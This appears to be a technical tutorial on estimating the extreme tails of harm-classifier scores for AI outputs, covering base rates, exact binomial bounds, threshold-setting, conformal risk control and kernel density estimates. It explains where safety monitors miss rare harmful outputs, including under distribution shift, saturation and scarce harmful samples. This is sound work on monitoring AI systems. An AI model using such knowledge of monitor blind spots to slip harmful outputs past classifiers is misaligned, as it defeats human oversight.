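# Modelling the tails of classifier scores for rare harmful outputs

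## Scores, thresholds and base rates

A harm classifier is a program that gives each piece of text from an AI system a score, which is higher the more likely the text is to be harmful. Developers use these scores to block outputs, select them for human review and measure how often a model misbehaves. Nearly everything a deployed chatbot writes is harmless, and the outputs that worry developers most can be rarer than one in a hundred thousand. A test sample of ordinary size therefore contains few or none of them, so any claim about the extreme scores depends on a model of how scores are distributed.

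### From text to flag

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a design that Google has deployed. Their classifier is a probe, a small model whose input is the internal activations of the large language model. These activations are numbers the language model already computes as it processes text. Google's probes look for cyber-attacks in users' prompts rather than in the model's outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to outputs. The probe reduces the activations to a single number, the logit z, which has no upper or lower limit. The designers want z to be below 0 for benign text and above 0 for harmful text. The sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a score s between 0 and 1, and z = log(s/(1 − s)) turns the score back into the logit.

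A language model can also produce a score by answering a question. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard model that begins its verdict with "Yes" (harmful) or "No". Its developers look at the most likely first tokens and separately add up the probabilities of the "Yes" variants and the "No" variants. The "Yes" sum divided by the total can serve as the score, and the log of the ratio of the "Yes" sum to the "No" sum is its logit.

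The logit matters here because the probability scale compresses differences near 0 and 1. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but their logits (4.6 and 9.2) are as far apart as those of 0.5 and 0.99. Anyone who studies extreme scores therefore has to choose a scale, and the choice matters more when a classifier saturates. Zhou (2026) found in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that some classifiers give clearly toxic texts nearly identical scores just below 1.

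A score of 0.9 generally does not mean a 90% chance of harm when harmful text is more common in the training data than in the traffic. Developers usually have to train on such data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for instance, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's classifiers on synthetic examples. It is safer to treat the score as a ranking and establish separately what a given score means.

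To turn the ranking into decisions, the system flags every output that scores at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms (flags on benign outputs) but increases misses (harmful outputs that are not flagged). *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) presents a detector of malicious speech and reports both rates on its test set. At a threshold of 0.10, the detector missed 1.55% of malicious clips and flagged 0.45% of benign ones. At 0.70, it missed 5.56% of malicious clips and flagged no benign ones.

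On a finite test set, these rates change in steps as the threshold moves, so the safe way to calculate one is to count cases directly. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines published software that interpolated between thresholds instead. For one classifier, the software reported a false-alarm rate of 50%, but direct counting found false alarms on 23 of 1,500 benign cases, or 1.5%.

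### Two distributions and their mixture

Benign outputs have one distribution of scores and harmful outputs have another. Write f₀ for the density of the benign scores and f₁ for the density of the harmful ones. A density describes how thickly scores crowd around each value, and the area under it between two values is the share of outputs that score between them. Live traffic mixes the two in proportion to the base rate π, the share of all outputs that are in fact harmful:

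f(s) = (1 − π) · f₀(s) + π · f₁(s)

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a score exceeds t. For benign scores it equals the false-alarm rate at threshold t, and for harmful scores it equals one minus the miss rate. An output is flagged when its score is at least t, so these equalities are exact for continuous scores but can fail for judges that return only a few values. Neither rate depends on π, because each is calculated within a single class. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk over safe cases only and the missed-detection risk over unsafe cases only.

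A quantile inverts the survival function by giving the score that a chosen share of outputs exceed. To hold false alarms at 0.1%, a developer sets the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of benign outputs exceed, which is the 99.9% quantile of the benign scores. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

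The remaining definition is the likelihood ratio, f₁(s)/f₀(s), which measures how much more common a score is among harmful outputs than among benign ones. Bayes' rule combines it with the base rate:

odds that an output with score s is harmful = [f₁(s)/f₀(s)] × [π/(1 − π)]

If one output in 100,000 is harmful, a score must be about 100,000 times as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones before an output with that score is as likely to be harmful as not. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to courts' predictions of violent crime, and notes that validation studies in that field seldom report what share of "high-risk" flags are correct.

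### A worked example

Suppose a system produces 10 million outputs, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier misses 10% of the harmful outputs and flags 0.1% of the benign ones, error rates that would look excellent on most test sets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Of roughly 10,090 flags, 90 are right, which is a precision (the share of flags that are right) of 0.9%. Catching all 100 harmful outputs would raise precision only to 1.0%. For half the flags to be right with the same 90 catches, the false-alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, to about 9 in a million. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 benign outputs would contain, on average, 0.09 scores above the threshold. The threshold is therefore probably higher than every benign score in the test set, and setting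 it requires a guess about the shape of the distribution beyond those scores.

This result depends heavily on the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) warns of the base-rate fallacy, in which a detector with good nominal performance produces mostly false alarms because the event is rare. It evaluates its monitors at a base rate of 8%, at which 98.7% of the flags from the classifier in the table would be correct. But the 8% is the share of malicious *queries* in chat logs, which the benchmark uses as the closest available proxy, and most models refuse most such queries.

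Tested detectors also lose precision as attacks become rarer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests one with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a random attack outscores a random non-attack 87.9% of the time. At a threshold that catches 80% of attacks, its precision is 7.6% when attacks make up 2% of cases and 0.4% when they make up 0.1%.

Even when a test finds no false alarms, precision can remain uncertain. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial moderation service, found no false alarms on its 236 gambling-harm cases, but the sample is small enough that the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.2%. At a 1% base rate, precision is 100% using the point estimates and 20% using the pessimistic ends of the intervals.

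### Which tail, and which data

"The tail" of classifier scores can mean the upper tail of the benign scores, the lower tail of the harmful scores, or the frequency of very high scores or risks over a whole deployment. Each requires different data.

False alarms come from the upper tail of the benign scores, and benign outputs are easy to collect. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, even an unlabelled sample of traffic is almost purely benign, so it can be used to estimate all but the very top of that tail. If the threshold in the worked example were raised until only one benign output in a million crossed it, the 10 million outputs would produce about 10 false alarms, possibly mixed with dozens of harmful outputs, and separating them would require labels. The sample must also resemble the deployment traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of several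 monitors to flag 1% of WildChat prompts, and the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another public chat collection.

Misses come from the lower tail of the harmful scores, where data are scarcest because someone must find harmful outputs before examining their scores. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of disallowed content for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in ChatGPT. Across content categories and model versions, the rates range from 0.1 per 100,000 assistant turns (extremism) to 110 (sexual content). They are based on automated graders that the researchers call validated but possibly imperfect. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, collecting 100 harmful outputs by random sampling would require labelling about 10 million outputs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates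 of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states that, for a fixed relative precision, the number of labels needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for a policy area on a content platform. With that budget and a rate of 1 in 100,000, random sampling would find at most one harmful output a day on average.

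Searching with the classifier makes harmful outputs easier to find, but if reviewers label only what it flags, they never see the harmful outputs it misses, and the sample is unsuitable for estimating f₁. Developers mostly use harmful examples from other sources instead. Kramár and colleagues measure false alarms on benign datasets and misses on separate sets of attacks, which include known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and automated red teaming. This is reasonable, but it gives the score distribution of attacks that somebody thought to collect, and the lower tail of f₁ in deployment may be quite different.

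Estimating how often extreme scores or risks will occur over a whole deployment requires a representative sample of traffic and a rough estimate of total traffic. Labels are needed only to interpret high scores as harm. Sample size limits these estimates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations but reports that the method still cannot measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

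### The score of an output and the risk of a query

Some research on rare harms models the probability that a query produces a harmful output, rather than classifier scores. Language models sample their outputs at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an output sampled for that query shows a given behaviour.

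Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one output per query can miss many queries that sometimes produce harmful outputs. They gave several models 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark and scored the outputs with the benchmark's judge, which returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when it gave one output per query and always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per query, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful output.

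Classifier scores and elicitation probabilities are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier rates an output with a score of 0.01 as benign. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 produces a harmful output about once in a hundred tries, and that output may score 0.99. When a thresholded classifier defines the behaviour, as it does for Angell and colleagues, a query's elicitation probability is the share of its outputs that score at or above the threshold, and the average of these probabilities over all queries is the flag rate of the traffic. Jones and colleagues mostly don't use a classifier, and instead compute the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model.

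So a result about one tail doesn't transfer to the other. Zhou took one completion for each of 30,000 prompts and studied the tail of their toxicity scores. Jones and colleagues studied the tail of elicitation probabilities *across queries*, and from it they forecast three deployment-wide risks:

- the worst-query risk, which is the largest elicitation probability among n queries;
- the behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level;
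- the aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n queries yields the behaviour when each gets one output, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be large even when each query looks safe. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the same research, notes that evaluations may use thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day.

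### Five ways to go past the data

Counting uses the share of test outputs beyond the threshold, with a confidence limit, and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Smoothing, usually with a kernel density estimate, replaces each observation with a small bump so that the estimated density doesn't drop to zero in every gap. Parametric methods fit a single family, such as a normal curve for the logits, to all the scores and read the tail off the fitted curve. Extreme value methods discard most of the data and fit only the exceedances over a high value, typically with a generalized Pareto distribution. The remaining approach deliberately makes harmful outputs common in the data, by steering the model or by choosing what to label, and then corrects for this.

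These approaches differ mainly in how they treat scores above the highest one observed. Counting gives only an upper bound on the probability of such scores, while a fitted tail gives an estimate. That estimate is useful if real scores are regular enough to extrapolate, but misleading if the deployment contains a hidden mode, a rare kind of high-risk input absent from the test sample. The approaches also differ in how many labelled harmful outputs they need, and in how much their accuracy drops if the highest scores belong to odd benign texts instead of harmful ones. Since a tail model can err towards too many misses or too many false alarms, the choice between approaches also depends on how serious each kind of error is.

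## Counting exceedances without fitting a curve

The simplest way to estimate a the false-alarm rate p at a fixed threshold is to score n fresh benign outputs and count how many reach it. If the outputs are independent draws from the deployment traffic, the count follows a binomial distribution whose only unknown is p. This holds for any score distribution, even one with two humps, a heavy tail or many identical scores just below 1. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that models of continuous data are often only approximations, but for counts one can often be sure that the binomial model is accurate. The case for counting is that it avoids the extra assumption about unobserved scores that any fitted tail needs.

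### Bounds from zero events and from a few

Suppose none of the n outputs reaches the threshold. With a false-alarm rate of p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

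If x outputs reach the threshold, the Clopper-Pearson bound follows the same logic. It is the rate at which x or fewer events would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. Statistical software solves the equation as the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. For a test on 10,000 benign outputs it gives these bounds:

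| False alarms | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% |

These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so after zero events its upper end is about 3.7/n.

Statisticians call the method exact because the bound holds at least 95% of the time whatever the true rate is. But Thulin finds that the two-sided exact interval is longer than the usual approximate ones by about 1/n on average, which is trivial for common events but not for events that occur about once per sample. After zero events, the Jeffreys bound (a Bayesian bound whose prior is meant to carry little information) is about 1.9/n, compared with 3/n for the exact bound. However, if the true rate is 2.5/n, a sample contains no events 8% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound is then too low. The introductory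 textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is much worse, because after zero events its width is zero.

### Setting the threshold from the same scores

The bounds above hold for a threshold that the developer fixed before seeing the scores. Developers often start instead from a false-alarm budget and look for a threshold that meets it. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold at which the observed false-alarm rate is within budget. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a budget of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. This is expected, because a sample quantile is roughly as likely to fall below the true quantile as above it.

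Neyman-Pearson classification puts a limit on one kind of error and minimises the other. Tong and colleagues achieve the limit with what they call an umbrella algorithm, since it works with any classifier that produces a score. Applied to false alarms, with a budget α and a tolerance δ for the chance of exceeding it, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Set aside n benign outputs that played no part in training the classifier.
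2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest, t₁ to tₙ. Each one is a candidate threshold.
3. For each rank k, calculate v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · (1 − α)ʲ · αⁿ⁻ʲ.
4. Find the lowest k for which v(k) is at most δ.
5. Flag every new output that scores above tₖ.

The quantity v(k) is the probability that a threshold at tₖ breaks the budget. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of benign outputs exceed. The threshold breaks the budget only if tₖ is below q, which means at least k of the n scores are below q. Each score is below q with probability 1 − α, so the probability that at least k of them are is a binomial sum. With tied scores, v(k) is an upper bound on the probability of breaking the budget, not its exact value.

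The safest candidate is the highest score, tₙ, for which v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ. If even that exceeds δ, the method has no answer. The smallest usable sample is therefore

n = log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up.

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a false-alarm budget of 5% requires 59 benign outputs, a budget of 0.1% requires 2,995, and a budget of 1 in 100,000 requires 299,572. This is the rule of three solved for the sample size. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), a follow-up on sample sizes, notes that the requirement applies only to the outputs set aside. The size of the training data affects how many harmful outputs the classifier misses, but not whether the false-alarm guarantee holds.

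A minimal sample is wasteful, though, because the threshold has to sit at the highest benign score. For a budget of 0.1% and 95% confidence, larger samples allow lower thresholds:

| Benign outputs set aside | Threshold | True false-alarm rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | highest score | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.084% |

With 2,995 outputs the developer uses only a third of the budget on average, and pays for the unused part in misses.

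Benign outputs are easy enough to collect that even a sample of 299,572 is realistic. They can come from unlabelled traffic, but at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size contains about three harmful outputs. These probably score near the top, so they would push the threshold up and cause misses. Reviewers can avoid this by labelling outputs from the highest score downwards until they reach a benign one, which should take few labels unless the harmful outputs score lower than expected. Certifying the rate of 9 in a million required in the worked example would take about 333,000 benign outputs.

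Independent outputs are harder to collect than a large number of outputs. Tong and colleagues list the need for independence as a limitation of their algorithm, and outputs from one conversation are rarely independent. If 300,000 outputs come from 30,000 conversations of ten turns, and false alarms affect whole conversations at once, the sample holds only 30,000 independent trials. Zero false alarms would then certify a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 100,000. Saturated scores cause a different problem. If the highest benign score equals the classifier's maximum, no output can score above it, and the algorithm meets its false alarm limit by flagging nothing.

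### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a guarantee on average instead of one that holds with high probability. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a loss between 0 and some maximum B that can only fall as a setting λ becomes more cautious. For false alarms, λ is the threshold, and a benign output has a loss of 1 if it is flagged and 0 otherwise. For misses, lowering the threshold is the cautious direction, and the loss is 1 for each harmful output that escapes. The method chooses the least cautious λ that satisfies

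[n/(n + 1)] · (average loss on n calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With a loss of 0 or 1, this reduces to (errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. In effect, the developer assumes the next case will be an error and checks whether the average is still at most α. The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

For the proof, suppose someone could see all n + 1 losses, including the next one, and picked the least cautious setting at which their average was at most α. If the order of the cases carries no information, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is their average, which is at most α. The developer's setting is at least as cautious, because it allows for the worst possible next loss, so the expected loss there can't be higher.

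The method requires the cases to be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution meet this requirement. The method doesn't assume any particular shape for the score distribution.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with 1,000 random splits of the data for each:

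| Task | Calibration cases | Limit α | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding polyps in images | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Labelling objects in photographs | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Classifying images in a hierarchy | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Answering questions | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

The means are just inside their limits, as the theory predicts. The standard deviations imply that many individual splits exceeded their limits, although part of that spread is noise from the finite test sets. The limits are also thousands of times higher than the rates that matter for rare harms.

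The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the expectation is taken over both the calibration data and the test case. This makes the guarantee weaker than that of the umbrella algorithm, but it requires fewer outputs. With 999 benign outputs and a threshold at the highest score, the expected false-alarm rate is 0.1%, but there is a 37% chance that the true rate for that particular threshold is higher. The umbrella algorithm requires 2,995 outputs to cut that chance to 5%. A developer who calibrates once and then screens millions of outputs should probably use the larger sample, because they rely on a single threshold and an average over other possible calibrations is little help.

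The loss must also move in only one direction as the threshold rises. Misses alone and false alarms alone both qualify, but their weighted sum doesn't, because raising the threshold increases misses and reduces false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail badly for such losses. Their repair replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at any more cautious setting. This doesn't help here, because if caution means a higher threshold, every harmful output counts as a miss at every setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives guarantees from stability, which roughly means that adding one case should hardly change the chosen setting.

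Exchangeability is the more serious worry, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that it may not hold in practice. Thresholds set on WildChat, for example, flagged a larger share of prompts in LMSYS-Chat. Low budgets are especially vulnerable to such shifts. Suppose that after calibration, 1 in 10,000 benign outputs is of a new kind, and the classifier flags all of them. Hardly any test would detect so small a change, but it would add ten times as many false positives as a budget of 1 in 100,000 allows. Angelopoulos and colleagues can correct for a shift by reweighting the calibration cases, but only if the developer knows or can estimate how much more common each kind of case has become. The umbrella algorithm and the exact bounds depend just as much on calibration traffic matching deployment traffic.

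### Controlling the worst outputs of a language model

The average loss can be low even when a few outputs are terrible. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, therefore control conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst cases, such as the 10% of prompts with the most toxic responses.

Their system samples several responses to each prompt and keeps those that a machine scorer rates below a threshold. The loss for the prompt is the worst *human* rating among the responses it keeps. Lowering the threshold can only remove responses, so it never raises the loss. The method uses a set of prompts with human ratings to calculate an upper confidence bound on the CVaR at each threshold. It then picks the highest threshold for which the bound stays within the target at that threshold and all lower ones. In deployment,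 the system resamples until a response scores below the chosen threshold.

The method guarantees, with for instance 95% confidence, that the CVaR of the human ratings stays within the target, provided the calibration prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as future prompts. This holds for any language model and machine scorer, although a bad scorer makes the system resample more often. The main version relies on a normal approximation, so its guarantee is exact only in the limit of many prompts. Two other, more cautious versions have guarantees that hold for finite samples.

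Chen and colleagues tested all three versions on 10,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, with 40 responses per prompt from Llama 2 7B, an open model. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. All three versions kept the CVaR within the targets, and the main version did so with the least resampling. The ratings that stood in for human judgement came from Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and the machine scorer was a copy of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on a biased sample. The experiment is therefore a fair check of the statistics but provides no evidence about human judgement.

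The tails were also not very extreme. The rarest was the worst 10% of prompts, or about 600 of the 6,000 in the calibration set. One of the cautious versions cannot estimate even the top 1.8% from the data, so it substitutes the worst possible rating there. For the worst 1 in 100,000, a calibration set of that size would contain 0.06 prompts on average, and any method that relies on counting would have to make the same substitution.

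### When the count is zero or the harmful outputs are few

A weakness of counting is that it gives the same bound for every threshold above the highest observed score. Suppose the top score among 10,000 benign outputs has a logit of 4. The 95% bound on the false-alarm rate is then 0.03% whether the threshold is at a logit of 5 or 20. Almost everyone would expect far fewer false alarms at 20, but the bound doesn't reflect that expectation.

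Counting becomes impractical much sooner for misses, because each trial requires a harmful output. A classifier that catches 50 out of 50 harmful outputs has a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on its miss rate. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 harmful outputs with no misses. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, finding that many by random sampling would take about 30 million outputs. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, repeat an old warning that zero false negatives in a small sample can make people unreasonably optimistic about a diagnostic test.

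An application by Tong and colleagues illustrates the effect of such scarcity. They applied their algorithm to forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations, and limited the rate of missed onsets. For their best classifier, they suggest that limiting this rate to 20% with 90% confidence is reasonable if forecasters will accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other cases. Because the algorithm sets aside half of the onsets, it could not provide a limit below 7.4% at that confidence level, whatever the false-alarm rate.

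Zero counts also leave precision uncertain, as the audit of a moderation service showed, and a larger sample doesn't help if the event is rarer still. *The First Positive*, an article on medical tests, describes a test that gave no false positives in 13,000 trials, for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct, and if it is at the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000, only 1.7% are.

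Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to any use of such bounds in decisions. They argue that a cautious bound can backfire in a later calculation, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose that one classifier caught 50 of 50 harmful outputs and another missed 40 of 1,000. The upper bounds on their miss rates are 5.8% and 5.2%, so a developer who compares bounds will choose the second, although the first probably misses less. Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend starting with a prior distribution that expresses everything known about the rate, then basing the decision on the whole updated distribution.

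Defenders of counting can reply that a prior, like a fitted curve, only helps if it is based on real knowledge, and little is known about how a new classifier scores harmful outputs that no one has found yet. They can argue that it is therefore honest to report only that the miss rate is somewhere below 5.8%, since a more precise figure would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions. The wide bound also allows for hidden modes, provided that the sample came from the deployment traffic. Any kind of input that makes up more than 3/n of that traffic had at least a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, and the bound covers rarer kinds.

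This reply is convincing for reporting, but less so for decisions. A developer has to choose a threshold, and a bound that is the same at logits of 5 and 20 gives no reason to prefer either. For false alarms, the difficulty is mostly practical, since collecting a few hundred thousand more benign outputs is usually enough to resolve it. For misses, the developer must either find more harmful outputs, which may require deliberately producing them, or make an assumption about the shape of the tail.

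## Smoothing the data with kernel density estimates

Counting gives one bound for every threshold above the highest observed score, and it can't give the likelihood ratio at a particular score, which requires a density. A kernel density estimate provides a density without committing the developer to any family of curves. It averages small bumps, called kernels, centred on the observations x₁ to xₙ, as the University of Helsinki's *Density estimation and cross validation* explains:

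f̂(x) = (1/nh) · Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here K is the kernel, usually a standard normal curve, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of each bump. A small bandwidth gives a jagged estimate, and a large one flattens real features.

The best argument for kernel density estimates is that they don't assume a parametric family, which could be wrong. Benign scores could easily have a second hump, for instance from crime fiction or medical questions that resemble harmful text. A kernel estimate shows that hump, while a single normal curve would blur it. Devroye and Penrod (1984), in *The Consistency of Automatic Kernel Density Estimates*, gave conditions under which the estimate converges to the true density at almost every point, whatever that density is, a guarantee that no parametric family offers. Roughly, the bandwidth must shrink towards zero as the sample grows, but slowly enough that the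 number of observations within one bandwidth keeps growing.

Kernel estimates can also give good likelihood ratios where data are plentiful. *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* (Morrison and Poh, 2018) describes a system that scores pairs of glass fragments to help decide whether they share a source. The system's designers fitted a kernel estimate to about 51,000 scores from different-source pairs and a parametric curve to 320 same-source scores. The log likelihood ratio cost measures the quality of such ratios, where 0 is perfect and 1 is uninformative (*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*). The glass system achieved 0.009, compared with 0.242 for two normal curves of equal variance. Logistic regression, with only two parameters, did about as well (0.007).

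### What happens beyond the data

Suppose 1,000 benign scores come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, on a scale with no upper limit. The true survival function is e^(−t). A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.25 is a reasonable choice, since a common rule of thumb gives 0.27. The estimated survival function is then

Ŝ(t) = (1/n) · Σ Φ((xᵢ − t)/h)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The highest of 1,000 such scores is about 7.5 on average, and the second highest about 6.5. For a sample with exactly those top scores, the estimates are roughly as follows:

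| Score | True survival probability | Kernel estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.000023 |
| 9 | 0.00012 | 10⁻¹² |
| 12 | 0.000006 | 10⁻⁷⁵ |

The estimate is good at a score of 4, fifteen times too low at 8, and effectively zero at 12, where the true probability is about 6 in a million. A developer who wants a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would set the threshold at 8.08 instead of the correct 11.5, and the true rate would be 31 times the target. Tightening the target to 1 in a million would raise the threshold only to 8.27, when it should be 13.8.

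This happens because the estimate uses one bandwidth, h, for the whole range of scores. For a Gaussian kernel, the relative standard error of the density estimate is about √(0.28/(n·h·f(x))), which grows as the density f(x) falls. In the example, it is about 5% at a score of 1 and 67% at a score of 6. A larger bandwidth reduces this error but distorts the estimate in the body of the distribution. With a bandwidth of 1, the estimated survival probabilities would be about 65% too high even at moderate scores.

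The tail also breaks up into separate bumps. The gap between the two highest scores in an exponential sample averages 1, or four bandwidths here. Halfway across a gap that wide, the estimated density is only 27% of its height at either score. Past the highest score, m, the other bumps have faded, so the estimate is (1/nh) · K((x − m)/h) and has the shape of the kernel, which the developer chose for convenience.

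Likelihood ratios suffer even more, because both densities can be wrong. If the highest benign score is m₀, the highest harmful score is m₁ and both estimates use the same Gaussian bandwidth, then beyond both of these scores

f̂₁(x)/f̂₀(x) ≈ (n₀/n₁) · exp[(m₁ − m₀)(2x − m₀ − m₁)/(2h²)]

Suppose there are 10,000 benign and 50 harmful outputs, both classes use a bandwidth of 0.25, and a new output has a logit of 8. If the top harmful logit is 6 and the top benign logit is 5.5, the estimated ratio of harmful to benign density is about 13 billion. If one odd benign text reverses those two numbers, the ratio is 3 in a million, so the output appears almost certainly benign because it scored so high. With unequal bandwidths, the class with the wider bandwidth has the higher estimated density at high enough logits, regardless of its top score. Standard rules give the smaller sample the wider bandwidth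 when the spreads are similar, so this would usually be the harmful class.

### Hall's result on kernel tails

This failure barely affects the usual measures of accuracy. Markovich (2005), in *Accuracy of transformed kernel density estimates for a heavy-tailed distribution*, judges estimates by mean integrated squared error, the average squared gap between the estimated and true densities, added up over all scores. In the example, an estimate of zero everywhere above 7.5 would add only 0.00000015 to this error.

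Kullback-Leibler loss is much more sensitive to the tail. It is the average of log(f(x)/f̂(x)) over the true distribution, so an estimate that is far too low can add a lot to the loss even where outputs are rare. At a score of 12 in the example, the log is about 156. Hall (1987), in *On Kullback-Leibler Loss and Density Estimation*, showed that the tails of both the kernel and the unknown density strongly affect this loss as the sample grows. With a Gaussian kernel, the log grows with the square of the distance from the highest observed score, so the loss is infinite at any sample size if the true distribution has infinite variance.

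Hall's companion paper, *On the use of compactly supported density estimates in problems of discrimination* (1987), advises against kernels that are exactly zero beyond some distance. They can lead to infinite loss when the developer chooses the bandwidth by likelihood cross-validation, which leaves out each observation in turn and checks how well the others predict it. When the top score is left out, the kernel around some other score has to extend far enough to cover it, so a single gap in the tail sets a minimum bandwidth for the whole distribution. In a standard exponential sample, the gap between the two highest values averages 1 however large the sample is, so the bandwidth cannot shrink to zero and the estimate is not consistent. Hall found that, with a suitable kernel, cross-validation minimises the loss in large samples.

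For rare harms, the loss's sensitivity to the tail is an advantage, and the loss should penalise an estimate of 10⁻⁷⁵. Some statisticians nevertheless fault the loss. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University advise against it for nonparametric estimates because the tails dominate it completely, and Broniatowski and colleagues (1989), in *On the relationship between stability of extreme order statistics and convergence*, call it "quite pathological". That objection is fair for someone who wants a picture of the whole distribution.

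### Repairs and what they assume

When scores are probabilities, the kernel density estimate is also biased near 0 and 1. Bumps centred near an edge extend past it, so the estimate assigns some probability to impossible scores and underestimates the density just inside the edge. Where the true density is positive at the edge, the estimate there converges to half the correct value. This matters for a saturated classifier, whose highest scores cluster just below 1.

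The standard repair is to transform the scores to an unlimited scale, smooth them there and transform back. *Probit transformation for kernel density estimation on the unit interval* (2013) develops this for the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a score s with logit z, the result is

f̂(s) = ĝ(z) / (s(1 − s))

where ĝ is the kernel estimate for the logits. Nothing can now leak past 0 or 1. But this assumes that one bandwidth suits the logits, and it leaves the problem beyond the highest score unsolved. If scores are spread evenly just below 1, their logits have almost exactly the exponential tail of the worked example. Whether real logits have tails as regular as that is an empirical question.

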